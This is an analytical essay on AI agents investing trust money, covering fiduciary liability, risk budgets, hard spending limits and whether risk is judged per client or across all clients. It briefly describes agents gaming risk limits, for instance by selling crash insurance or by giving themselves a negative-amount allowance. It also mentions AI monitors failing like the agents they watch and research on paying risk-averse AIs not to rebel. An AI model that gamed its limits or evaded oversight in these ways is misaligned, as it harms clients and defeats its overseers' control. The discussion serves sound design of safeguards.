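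Suppose a trustee wants an AI agent to run a widow's $500,000 trust. According to Palkowski, the trustee must first investigate the system's past results, data sources, risk controls and conflicts of interest, as well as the company that sells it. The trustee then specifies which decisions the agent may make, which assets it may buy and how much cash it must keep, but retains control of larger decisions, such as a change of objective. Once the agent is running, the trustee checks whether it has kept to those terms, and checks again whenever the company updates the model or the widow's circumstances change.

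These are sensible tasks for any trustee who uses AI, but the legal argument behind them is weaker. Section 9 assumes that the delegate can owe a duty. The Kansas Legislature went further in 2000 and made an investment agent liable to each beneficiary as if it were a fiduciary. Software can't pay damages or accept a court's jurisdiction. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that under the general law of agency an agent must be a "person", meaning an individual, an organization or another entity that can hold rights and obligations. Palkowski cites no case in which a court considered whether software could qualify.

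It seems more natural to treat the company that runs the system as the delegate, if it has agreed to manage the trust's investments. If the company has only sold a subscription, the trustee has bought a tool and is still making the investments.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the agent puts 60% of the widow's trust into one company, whose shares then halve. The trust loses $150,000.

| Arrangement | What the trustee answers for | Whom else the trust can sue |
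|---|---|---|
| The trustee hired a firm that uses AI | Choosing, instructing and reviewing the firm | The firm, under section 9 |
| The trustee subscribed to an AI agent, and the court treats the software as the delegate | Choosing, instructing and reviewing the software | Perhaps the seller, under the contract |
| The trustee subscribed to an AI agent, and the court treats it as a tool | The concentrated holding itself | Perhaps the seller, under the contract |

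If the software counts as the delegate, a careful trustee is not liable for the loss, and what the widow can recover depends on the seller's contract. If that contract caps damages at a year's fees of $1,200, she recovers less than 1% of the loss. This is a strong reason for courts to reject Palkowski's reading. It makes sense for Section 9 to release a careful trustee when someone else has taken on a duty to the trust, but here nobody has.

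Treating the agent as a tool protects the widow better, because the trustee's own duty to diversify then applies to the holding. This approach will also discourage some trustees from using software that invests better than they do. They can avoid the problem by hiring a firm that accepts the duty in writing, though the firm will charge for the risk.

Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver on a similar gap in agency law. Because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI less. Kolt would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would give the company that deploys the system fiduciary duties covering what the system undertook to do, and would not let the company disclaim them in its standard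 terms of service. Under that rule the widow could sue the seller. For now the question is "really unresolved", as Sebastian Benthall of New York University says in IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*.

### Choosing a system that nobody can fully explain

The main objection is that a trustee can't prudently select a system whose workings are hidden. *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management*, an article by the law firm Venable, points out that even developers struggle to explain some outputs, and that an adviser who can't explain a trade will have trouble showing care. Palkowski concedes that opacity may make prudent selection harder to prove. Kolt adds that AI agents are also opaque because outsiders know little about how companies train and test them.

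Human managers are opaque too, so trustees have always relied on qualifications, records and interviews. But a track record is much weaker evidence than it looks. Tracz (2026) argues in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule* that markets are hard for AI because they change over time, they supply limited data, and most of what moves prices is noise.

Suppose a system's true average return is 2 percentage points a year above the market's, and the yearly gap between the two has a standard deviation of 10 points. After T years, the uncertainty in the average gap (its standard error) is 10/√T points. The usual test for ruling out luck requires the average gap to be at least twice its standard error, so 10/√T must be no more than 1. That takes 100 years, and the market will have changed long before then.

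An estimate of an AI's average annual return relative to the market, based on five years of results, has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If a seller tests a hundred versions with no skill on the same five years, the best will typically appear to beat the market by about 11 points a year. A trustee who sees only that version's record would probably take it as evidence of skill.

This arithmetic applies equally to human stock pickers, so Tracz's reasons don't show that a trustee should prefer a person to an AI. They are reasons against paying anyone to beat the market without good evidence of skill.

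A trustee can learn more about an AI agent by testing the parts of the job where luck matters less. The trustee could give the agent descriptions of two hundred invented trusts and see whether it keeps enough cash for a widow's payments and avoids buying tax-exempt bonds for a charity that pays no tax. A test that long would be impractical with a human manager. In *Risk #3* (2026), its guidance for investment advisers, the law firm Proskauer similarly recommends that staff who can't explain how a tool works at least know what information it considers, how to tell when it is failing and when to override it.

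On this view, opacity alone doesn't make it imprudent to use an AI system, but a trustee who can neither test the system nor get answers from its seller should choose something else.

### Knowing what an adviser uses

Many trustees will first encounter AI through an adviser they hired. Tracz argues that, because of AI's limitations, reasonable care includes knowing whether and how the adviser uses it, and that the trustee should cover that use in the periodic review. In the introduction to the article, which LexBlog reprints, Tracz assumes that AI will play a part in trust investing and looks for a workable way to judge its use.

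Lawyers give pension managers much the same advice. According to 401kTV's *AI Is Changing Retirement Plans And Fiduciary Risk Is Evolving With It*, Melissa Ostrower of the law firm Jackson Lewis tells them to ask providers how they use AI and who is responsible if it goes wrong, and to update their contracts. The answers can also affect the portfolio, because a trust that divides its money between two advisers may be relying on the same model for both.

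A review of returns alone can miss important risks. The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) describes a portfolio that slowly becomes concentrated although no single trade breaks a limit. It recommends checking how often an agent operates close to its limits, when people have overridden it and who can change its settings. Oversight can also fail without AI agents. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma settled charges for $90 million after a researcher altered its live trading models for nearly four years without adequate supervision.

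The CFA Institute article argues that because an agent may make thousands of small decisions, a manager's "reasonable basis" now has to lie in the system's design instead of in each trade. This fits the prudent investor rule, which already judges trades as parts of a strategy, provided that somebody examines the strategy. Kolt warns that people can't keep up with fast agents, and that AI systems assigned to monitor those agents may fail in the same ways.

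### The higher standard for experts

Section 2(f) of the UPIA requires trustees to use any special skills they have, or that they claimed to have in order to get the position. A bank that wins trust business by advertising expert AI investing therefore can't defend a poor decision by showing that an ordinary relative serving as trustee would have made it too. Mississippi's statute, as Pocket Law prints it, applies a similar rule to delegates, requiring an investment agent who claims special investment skills to use them.

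It is less clear how the section applies to an amateur. A nephew who runs a family trust does not become an expert by subscribing to a capable AI model, because he may not be able to tell when its advice is wrong. But once most careful amateurs consult such a model before investing, a court might reasonably ask why the nephew didn't.

Kolt considers applying this principle to AI agents themselves, so that an agent built for investing would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. This could discourage well-funded companies such as OpenAI and Google from building specialized agents and leave that work to smaller companies with less reliable products.

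If the legal standard depends on how a product is labeled, developers have an incentive to leave out specialist training. The law could remove that incentive by holding any agent that a company allows to trade in a trust's account to the standard of a professional manager, whether the company calls it an investment specialist or a general assistant.

### What securities regulators require

Trustees answer mainly to state trust law, but the advisers they hire usually answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as well. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics", including AI, that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest when such technology put the firms' interests ahead of investors'. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, but some articles published since then, including Palkowski's and one by Venable from December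 2025, describe it as pending.

Even without the proposal, which was about loyalty, advisers owe their clients both loyalty and care. Proskauer expects examiners to concentrate on care by asking whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its AI tools. In December 2025 the director of the SEC's investment management division asked whether an AI agent might itself have to register and who is liable when its output is wrong, but he did not settle either question.

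Other regulators have also relied on existing duties. Palkowski reports that staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American derivatives markets, advised firms in 2024 that their obligations are the same whether they build an AI tool or buy one. The European Union's markets regulator expects financial institutions to take full responsibility for the AI they deploy, according to Venable.

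### Teaching a model the standard

A trustee would have less to worry about if the AI itself applied the prudent investor rule. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) treat the rule as an example of how a general duty of care applies in a specific context. A designer would identify the setting, the people the system serves and their interests, and then apply that setting's standard of care. They argue that the rule makes this easier for trusts because it defines the beneficiaries' interests by portfolio theory and reduces the job to "maximizing risk adjusted returns".

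Maximizing extra return per point of volatility leaves out half of the rule. Suppose a portfolio is expected to earn 6 points a year more than a bank deposit, with a volatility of 15%. Its extra return is 0.4 points for each point of volatility. Moving half the money into the deposit cuts the extra return to 3 points and the volatility to 7.5%, so the ratio is still 0.4. Maximizing this ratio would therefore give a system no basis for treating the widow differently from the young heir.

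*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) proposes putting the legal standard into an AI agent's instructions. Nay imagines a client who tells an agent to maximize her expected wealth at retirement, and the agent takes wild risks. When the instruction is changed to maximize the probability of a comfortable minimum, she ends up rich on paper with assets she can't sell. Adding "serve as a fiduciary to me" would bring in what courts have already decided about such conduct. The prudent investor rule covers both faults, since a trustee must consider risk tolerance and the need for cash.

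To test whether models understood the standard, Nay collected more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model broke these into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of it. After filtering, just over 500 opinions remained. Three OpenAI models then saw only the situation and the action, and predicted whether the court had approved. The newest was right 78% of the time, its predecessor 73% and a smaller 2020 model 27%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

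Current models are far stronger, so the scores now matter less than the method. The best-scoring model had also written the labels, and paralegals had not yet finished checking them. Several steps in Nay's sample case, against M&T Bank, restate the plaintiffs' allegations, so the label may record an accusation rather than a finding.

Nay also suggests training models on such labels. Each label is a verdict on one action, so unless the description includes the rest of the portfolio, a model could learn to treat second mortgages as imprudent in themselves, much as judges did under the prudent man rule. Better training examples would put the same purchase in different portfolios, prudent in some and imprudent in others.

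*My Co-Pilot, My Friend*, a November 2026 paper by Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of MIT, addresses this question. Its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), compares language models with older robo-advisors (automated investment services) on the duties of care and loyalty. It also sets out a research agenda that includes "compliance modules" and working with regulators to design the rules. A module that blocked concentrated purchases would have prevented the widow's loss, but it could not have repaid her, so her trustee would still need a firm that had accepted the duty.

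## Writing a risk limit for an AI agent

The law requires a trustee to take an amount of risk "reasonably suited to the trust". Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that AI systems need broad legal standards of this kind because nobody can write an if-then rule for every situation in advance. But a program that checks trades cannot calculate what "reasonably" means, so the owner has to turn the standard into a number before the agent starts. This number is the risk budget, a limit on the total risk the agent may take over a period, which the agent may allocate as it sees fit.

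With a budget, the prudent investor rule becomes a problem in two parts:

- maximize the expected return of the whole account, after costs
- keep a measure of the whole account's risk within the budget

The risk budget takes the place of a statement of risk tolerance. The limit does not need a separate diversification rule, because an agent that diversifies can earn more within the same budget.

### Working out the limit

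Suppose the owner of $100,000 accepts at most a 5% chance of losing more than 10% in a year. Turning this into a limit on volatility takes three assumptions. Deposits pay a safe 2%. Each point of volatility brings an extra 0.4 points of expected return. Yearly returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which one result in twenty falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. If the account's volatility is σ, its return in a one-in-twenty bad year is

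2 + 0.4σ - 1.645σ = 2 - 1.245σ percent

This equals -10% when σ is 12/1.245, or about 9.6%. An account reaches that limit with about 60% of its money in a stock fund with 16% volatility and the rest in deposits. The fund's expected return is 8.4% and the deposits return 2%, so the account's expected return is 5.84%.

The agent now holds $60,000 in the fund and $40,000 in deposits. It proposes to move $10,000 from the deposits into shares of one chipmaker. The shares have a volatility of 40% and a correlation of 0.6 with the fund, and the agent expects them to return 12%. The trade would raise the account's expected return to 6.8%, but it would also raise its volatility to 12.4% and the chance of losing more than 10% to almost 9%. The program that enforces the limit blocks the trade.

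The agent then proposes to put $10,000 into a commodity fund, taking $3,000 from the stock fund and $7,000 from the deposits. The commodity fund has a volatility of 20%, a correlation of 0.1 with the stock fund and an expected return of 5%. The account would have a volatility of 9.5% and a 4.7% chance of losing more than 10%, and its expected return would rise to 5.95%. The program accepts the trade. The improvement is worth about $108 a year, well above the $13 of trading costs. If the 5% forecast had ignored a 1% annual charge on the commodity fund, that charge would take nearly all of the improvement.

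Like the correlation estimates, the forecasts should not come from the agent, because a higher expected return loosens this limit. If the program had accepted a 48% return forecast for the chipmaker, it would have allowed the trade, even though the shares would have been just as risky.

The bell curve is the weakest of the three assumptions. It implies that this stock fund would lose more than a third of its value about once in 220 years, but American shares lost that much in 1931, 1937 and 2008. The owner should therefore also see how much the account would lose in a specific disaster. If shares fell by 40%, for example, it would lose about 23% after interest on the deposits. Someone who agreed to "a 5% chance of losing more than 10%" may not have expected a loss that large.

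### A cap on the total, not on each action

Machine learning has a standard method that closely matches this two-part problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and reaches a new state. The odds of each outcome depend only on the current state and the action.

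A constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, also attaches a cost to each action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the goal as choosing the policy π, a rule for picking actions, that

maximizes J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected total reward over a run, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. For an investing agent, the reward could be the return after fees and the cost could be a measure of loss. Because the limit applies to the total, the agent may take a high-cost action if lower costs elsewhere keep the expected total within d, much as a trustee may hold a risky asset in a suitable portfolio.

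Many training methods enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty. The trainer subtracts λ times the cost from each reward, raises λ when the agent's average cost is over the limit and lowers λ when it is under. If λ settles at 2, the agent learns to accept another $100 of expected cost only for more than $200 of expected reward.

A limit on expected cost still allows rare, very large losses. Suppose the cost is the number of dollars lost beyond the first $10,000, and the limit is $500 a year on average. An agent that loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $60,000 in the other one meets the limit exactly. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that, in a chemical reactor, a cap on the expected cost of overheating does not prohibit any particular episode of overheating. Proposals for regulation can have the same problem.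 *CENTRY* (2026) bases its risk budget for AI systems on the expected magnitude of harm over a period, so a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar disaster would count the same as a certain loss of $1,000.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter limits, which can apply at every step, to the probability of failure, or to the worst outcomes. The owner's 5% limit is a limit on the probability of failure. It fits the standard method if the cost is 1 when the account ends the year down more than 10% and 0 otherwise, because the average cost is then the probability of such a year.

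### Which measure of risk

A penalty of 1 for every failed year treats an 11% loss the same as a 90% loss. An agent can exploit this, even unintentionally. Suppose it sells insurance against market crashes, and its account gains 8% in 96% of years and loses 40% in the other 4%. The table compares this strategy with the stock fund and deposits.

| | 60% stock fund, 40% deposits | Selling crash insurance |
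|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Volatility | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Chance of losing more than 10% | just under 5% | 4% |
| Average result in the worst 5% of years | 14% loss | 30% loss |

Selling insurance is better by the first three measures. The last row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. It is the only measure in the table that shows the danger.

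Variance, the square of volatility, is easy to calculate and to combine across holdings, which is why portfolio theory uses it. But an unusually good year raises variance just as a bad one does, and many small losses can produce the same variance as one ruinous loss.

The maximum fall from a peak includes losses within the year that the yearly return can leave out. An account that goes from $100,000 to $130,000 and then to $95,000 is down 5% for the year but has fallen 27% from its peak. That matters to an owner who might have to withdraw the money at any time. But the measure covers only past losses, so an agent selling crash insurance can show a perfect record until a crash.

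CVaR best measures the losses the owner worries about, but it is hard to estimate. Twenty years of returns include only one year in the worst 5%, so the estimate has to rely on simulated markets.

Researchers have begun to use such measures on language-model agents. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, gave an agent one safety budget for a whole task. Before each step, their system samples several possible outcomes, scores the harm in each and takes an average that gives the worst outcomes the most weight. It then compares the result with what remains of the budget. Harm that the scoring does not recognize is not counted. In a test with a Llama model, 44% of direct attacks succeeded, down from 88% without a defense, with no loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

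### A good bet that ruins most accounts

Averages are also misleading when an agent bets repeatedly. Suppose a bet gains 50% or loses 40% with equal chance. Its expected return is +5%, so an agent that maximizes expected return will stake the whole account every time. A gain followed by a loss turns $100,000 into $150,000 and then $90,000, a fall of 10%, and the reverse order gives the same result.

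After twenty rounds, the median account has had ten gains and ten losses. Each gain and loss together shrink the account by 10%, so it holds about $35,000 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Three-quarters of accounts have lost money. The average is still about $265,000, because the luckiest 6% of accounts hold about two-thirds of all the money.

That average is little comfort to an owner, who has only one account. If the agent stakes half the account each time, a gain and a loss cancel exactly and the median account stays at $100,000. If it stakes a quarter, the median account grows to about $113,000. The bet was worth taking, and a limit on each stake would have made a ruinous policy sensible. A cap on average losses might not have, since the average account was growing.

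### Gambling to recover, and spending what is left

A limit can create bad incentives. Suppose the account stands at $88,000 near the end of the year, below the $90,000 that marks a 10% loss. The agent finds a bet with an 80% chance of winning $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $10,000. On average the bet loses $400. But if the agent's score depends only on whether the account ends below $90,000, the bet cuts the chance of failure from 100% to 20%, so the agent has an incentive to take it.

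Counting the size of the shortfall removes this particular incentive to bet, because the account is $2,000 short without the bet and has an expected shortfall of $2,400 (20% of $12,000) with it. A simpler safeguard is a rule that once the account has passed its limit, the agent may only reduce risk until the owner has looked at the account.

The opposite problem arises after a good year. Suppose the account has grown to $108,000 by the start of December. It could lose $18,000 without ending the year down by more than 10%. With one month left, the agent could borrow to hold more than twice the account's value in the stock fund and have less than a 5% chance of breaching the yearly limit. An agent that maximizes expected return would do so, even though its owner thought the limit meant holding about 60% in shares.

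Unused budget should therefore expire. The owner can keep the 9.6% volatility limit in force every day, whatever has happened since January, and can add limits over shorter periods. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) recommends short windows to contain sudden bursts of activity and longer ones for slow campaigns.

### Could the agent itself be cautious?

Budgets constrain an agent from outside. Several researchers have proposed training caution into the agent. The fullest proposal is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, and its main concern is AI systems that turn out to have harmful goals. It recommends that an agent's satisfaction, or utility, from having w dollars should follow

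u(w) = 1 - e^(-αw)

The agent's utility curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. With α at 0.01, the agent would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is worth only about $38 to it. It would also prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The hope is that a company could pay such an agent a small wage not to rebel.

That curve would be useless for investing a client's savings. An agent that applied it to the $100,000 account would put only $250 into the stock fund, and it would put in the same $250 if the account contained $1 million. The best amount is the fund's expected return above deposits, divided by α times the fund's variance, or 0.064/(0.01 × 0.0256). To match the owner's limit, α would have to be about 240 times smaller.

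Thornley and MacAskill anticipate this by applying their curve only to resources that belong to the AI. They suggest paying the agent in a way that makes it take whatever risks the client wants, as hedge funds do with traders. They also favor the curve because an agent that follows it ignores unrelated risks elsewhere in its finances, so trainers can mark each choice right or wrong without knowing what else it owns. But a trustee has to consider the beneficiaries' other resources, so this feature makes the curve a poor model of prudence.

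The curve does have one property that an owner might like. If an agent that follows it dislikes each of a series of independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole series. Another cautious agent might take a gamble many times that it would refuse to take once, because it expects the results to average out.

Training models to be risk-averse has worked only in part. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. It chose the safe option about 70% of the time, up from 2%, which they judge too inconsistent for a failsafe. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to behave as though a written description of a risk-averse character were always in their instructions. In the two models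 where this worked best, the caution carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to money held for another user, which is the case that matters to a client. One model became too cautious on every gamble that tested its precision. All four models also became more inclined to prefer a smaller reward soon over a larger one later, which is a poor trait for an agent managing a pension.

Owners who can't retrain a model can still give it instructions, but these are imprecise. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave models a 13-question test of risk tolerance that financial planners use. One model scored 23 by default, 45 when told to be aggressive and 16 when told to be cautious. The instructions changed its risk tolerance but did not let the researchers set it at a chosen level. Further training did so more reliably, and showing the model examples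 gave unstable results. A cautious disposition is worth having, but a separate program still needs to enforce the budget.

### Hard limits beside the budget

In February 2026 an AI trading bot named Lobstar Wilde misread a social media user's request for a small donation and sent that user its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). A risk budget based on market prices would not have covered this risk, because it came from the agent's mistake. A rule requiring the owner's approval for any payment over $500 would have stopped the transfer, whatever the reason for it.

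Such caps are not enough on their own, because small actions add up. Mohammadi simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order was within its cap, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times that limit. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the limit. A running budget that deducted 52% of each order's value before the order went through kept exposure within the limit in all 300 runs. Splitting a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got all of it past the caps, but the budget let through only $459,000.

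Mohammadi also tested an automatic stop that halted buying once losses reached the limit. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit when the stop worked instantly, and at 2.2 times when news of the losses arrived late. Charging each order to the budget before it is placed avoids this delay, but the budget admitted only 14% of the orders in the rush and presumably rejected some that the company would have wanted. This method also depends on correct charges. Losses can exceed the limit if several orders go wrong for the same reason and the program set their charges as if their risks were independent.

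*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a similar system modeled on insurance reserves. If the charge for an action exceeds what remains in the reserve, the program can substitute a smaller action or refer the decision to someone else, which is often more useful than refusing.

The limits should sit outside the agent. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft enforcement, which means telling the agent how much it has left, from hard enforcement, in which separate software stops it between actions. The details matter even for something as simple as a spending limit:

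- *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of agents overrunning budgets for computing, warns that a check made after each request lets one oversized request through. It recommends a cap at the provider as well as one for each agent.
- An agent that hands part of its work to another agent must also hand over part of its allowance, or the two could spend the same money twice. *Concordat* (2026), a software tool for AI agents, works this way, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving away less than nothing.

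Commercial products have started with hard limits. Robinhood (2026), the American brokerage, lets customers connect an AI agent to a separate account, and the agent can reach only the money in it. For card purchases, customers can set a spending limit and require their approval each time, and they can disconnect the agent at any time. These controls limit how much money an agent can lose, but they don't limit the risk it takes within the account, so an agent with $10,000 could put all of it into one company.

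The UPIA bans no type of investment, and its drafters might have objected to hard limits. In the comment that the Maine Legislature reprinted, they argue that close attention to risk and return protects beneficiaries better than such bans. This is a good argument against forbidding an agent to buy options, but it has less force against a cap on the size of any one action, which leaves every kind of investment open. The drafters also had in mind trustees who can be sued and who make a few considered decisions a month, whereas an agent can make a hundred in a minute, some of which may come from a misread message. Trust law also allows such caps, since a settlor may restrict what the trustee does.

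For the $100,000 account, a reasonable set of limits might be:

- volatility of at most 9.6% at all times, using estimates that the agent does not supply
- an average loss of at most 15% in the worst twentieth of simulated years
- at most $10,000 in any one trade, and $5,000 in any one company
- no borrowing, and no payment out of the account above $500 without the owner's approval
- no new risk after a 10% loss until the owner has reviewed the account

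An auditor can check each of these limits on any day of the year, without waiting for a loss. The limits will sometimes block rebalancing. If shares double, for example, rebalancing takes a $24,000 sale, which the cap on trades blocks as a single order. The owner could exempt trades that lower the account's volatility, but the exemption should not cover payments out of the account, because an agent could reduce volatility to zero by giving all the money away.

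## One client's portfolio or every client's together

Under trust law, courts judge a trustee one trust at a time, so a bank that has lost the money in one trust can't defend itself by showing that its other thousand trusts did well. Human trustees have rarely had reason to think about risk any other way. But a single AI model may run 100,000 accounts, and its developer can change how it treats risk in all of them with one round of training. So somebody has to decide whether to judge the agent's risks account by account or across all accounts together.

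### Whom the agent stands in for

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), calls this the "moral proxy problem". Her argument has five premises:

1. Today's AI agents are not morally responsible for what they do, so they act as proxies for people.
2. An agent can be a proxy for a "low-level" person, such as its user, or for a "high-level" one, such as a developer or regulator who controls many copies at once.
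3. Designers should frame the agent's decisions as that person would face them.
4. A person who faces a risky choice once may reasonably be cautious.
5. A person who settles many similar, independent choices at once should not be cautious, because the bolder policy will almost certainly do better in total.

A user's proxy should therefore be able to share the user's caution. A developer's or regulator's proxy should be risk-neutral, which means choosing the option with the best average result each time, so one agent can't serve as both kinds of proxy.

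In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue center can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, even with time to think, and finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. Somebody who turns down a gamble on money may have less use for the extra dollars, but the third life saved counts as much as the first, so choosing the certain rescue shows caution about risk itself.

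Suppose a regulator sets the policy for 100 such cases. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer gambles succeed. If the cases are independent, the chance of that is about 0.04%.

This result depends on the cases being independent. Suppose instead that they fall into groups, and that all the gambles in a group succeed or fail together, perhaps because the same storm has closed the same roads.

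| Independent events behind the 100 cases | Average number saved by gambling | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 150 | 6% |
| 10 | 150 | 17% |
| 1 | 150 | 50% |

In the last row, the regulator faces the original gamble with a hundred times as many lives at stake, and has as much reason to be cautious as anyone who faces it once.

The size of the advantage matters too. Thoma also considers a version in which the gamble has only a 34% chance of saving three people, so it saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 independent cases, it would still do worse than the certain rescue about 46% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 1% would take about 27,000 cases.

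### Why savings are different from rescues

Suppose an AI agent manages $100,000 for each of 10,000 clients and invests each client's money in a separate, independent venture with an even chance of gaining $30,000 or losing $20,000. The clients gain $50 million in total on average, with a standard deviation of only $2.5 million, so the developer is almost certain to see a large overall profit across all clients. But about 5,000 clients lose a fifth of their savings, and the other clients' gains don't compensate them because each client's portfolio is separate.

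The rescue case doesn't have this problem to the same degree. If the four victims chose a policy before knowing which accident they would be in, each would have a 25% chance of rescue if the team always went to the lone victim and a 37.5% chance if it always went to the three. The gamble on the three is better for every victim as well as for the regulator, so there is some reason to disregard the rescue center's caution. A cautious client's case is different because the client bears the risk.

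Thoma leaves the question open because both answers have serious drawbacks. One argument for the user's perspective is that people reasonably disagree about risk, so perhaps a company or government should let each person choose a setting. Another is that users are closer to the harm, since they decide whether to use the agent and live with what it does. But if cautious users get cautious agents, the total outcome will almost certainly be worse, and regulators would have to accept that.

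One argument for taking the developer's perspective is that developers settle thousands of decisions at once. Another is that luck partly determines which user's agent meets an emergency, so it may be fairer to hold the company responsible than the unlucky user. The drawbacks are that agents will sometimes make choices their users would reject even after reflection, and that companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make for themselves.

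Thoma thinks it becomes hard to maintain that developers and users share responsibility, as many writers would like to say, when different choices look best from the two perspectives. It seems unfair to blame a developer for a poor total that results from users' caution, or a user for a gamble that makes sense only as one of thousands.

According to Thoma, AI agents are usually trained to maximize the average of some score, which already favors the developer's answer. With savings, that answer would give the widow and the young heir the same portfolio. A developer that charges a percentage of assets also has a commercial reason to prefer risk neutrality, because its fee depends on the total across clients. Trust law takes the client's perspective, which seems right for savings.

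Thoma mentions the principle that if an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, it should adopt the most cautious one that is still reasonable. In investing, this could lead to the undue conservatism that the Restatement warns against, so it is better to ask the client.

### Does repetition make a bet acceptable?

Economists have argued about a version of this question since Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Samuelson offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The arithmetic is the same as in the rescue case. A hundred bets earn $5,000 on average and lose money only if the colleague wins 33 times or fewer, which has a chance of about 0.04%.

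Samuelson argued that the colleague was being inconsistent. If the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series, then after 99 tosses he would refuse the last one, however the others had gone. He should therefore prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The argument depends on the assumption that he maximizes expected utility, the average of how much he values each possible level of wealth.

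Samuelson thought the colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them, and should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose. Each owner becomes safer when more owners share the same ships. Subdividing is also the remedy for the 10,000 clients. If they pooled their ventures and each took an equal share, each would gain about $5,000 with a standard deviation of only $250. A pooled fund does this, but an agent that runs 10,000 separate accounts doesn't, even if their combined result looks good.

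Samuelson's critics have attacked his assumptions. Stephen Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that if the colleague would accept the single bet at some levels of wealth, he can refuse one bet and accept a long series without being inconsistent. Samuelson had noted this possibility in a footnote.

Another objection is that refusing the single bet at every level of wealth is itself very strange. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) works out what it implies. The next $200 can be worth no more to the colleague than the last $100 he already has, so each dollar of it is worth at most half as much. The same holds for each further $200. By the time he is $2,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most 0.2% of what a dollar is worth to him now. Hardly anybody values money like that, so the theory makes him consistent only by giving him an absurd attitude to wealth.

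Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows for caution without this result. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight smaller than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, a single bet is worth

-$100 + 0.5² × $300 = -$25

so the colleague refuses it. Two bets are worth -$12.50 and three are worth about +$9, so he accepts three or more. This matches what he said. But Thoma argues that people face small risks all their lives, and that someone who recognizes this and sticks to a plan should treat each one as part of a long series. The theory then recommends almost no caution about small bets. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that it can, and that such arguments do not defeat the theories that allow for it.

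The case for judging gambles together is strong within one account. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people two choices in 1981. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. An agent that considered each trade alone could make the same mistake with a client's money.

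When accounts have different owners, judging them one by one and judging them together each leave something out. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) describes a policy that gives one unit of income to one of two people by a coin toss. If a policymaker looks at each possible result first, the outcome is always unequal. If she first works out what each person can expect, the policy is perfectly equal, because each expects half a unit. Both approaches are reasonable, but they are incompatible. The second ignores whether people's results are correlated. A reviewer who scores each account separately and adds the scores will give the same total whether 1,000 accounts collapse in different years or on the same day.

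### How alike AI models are

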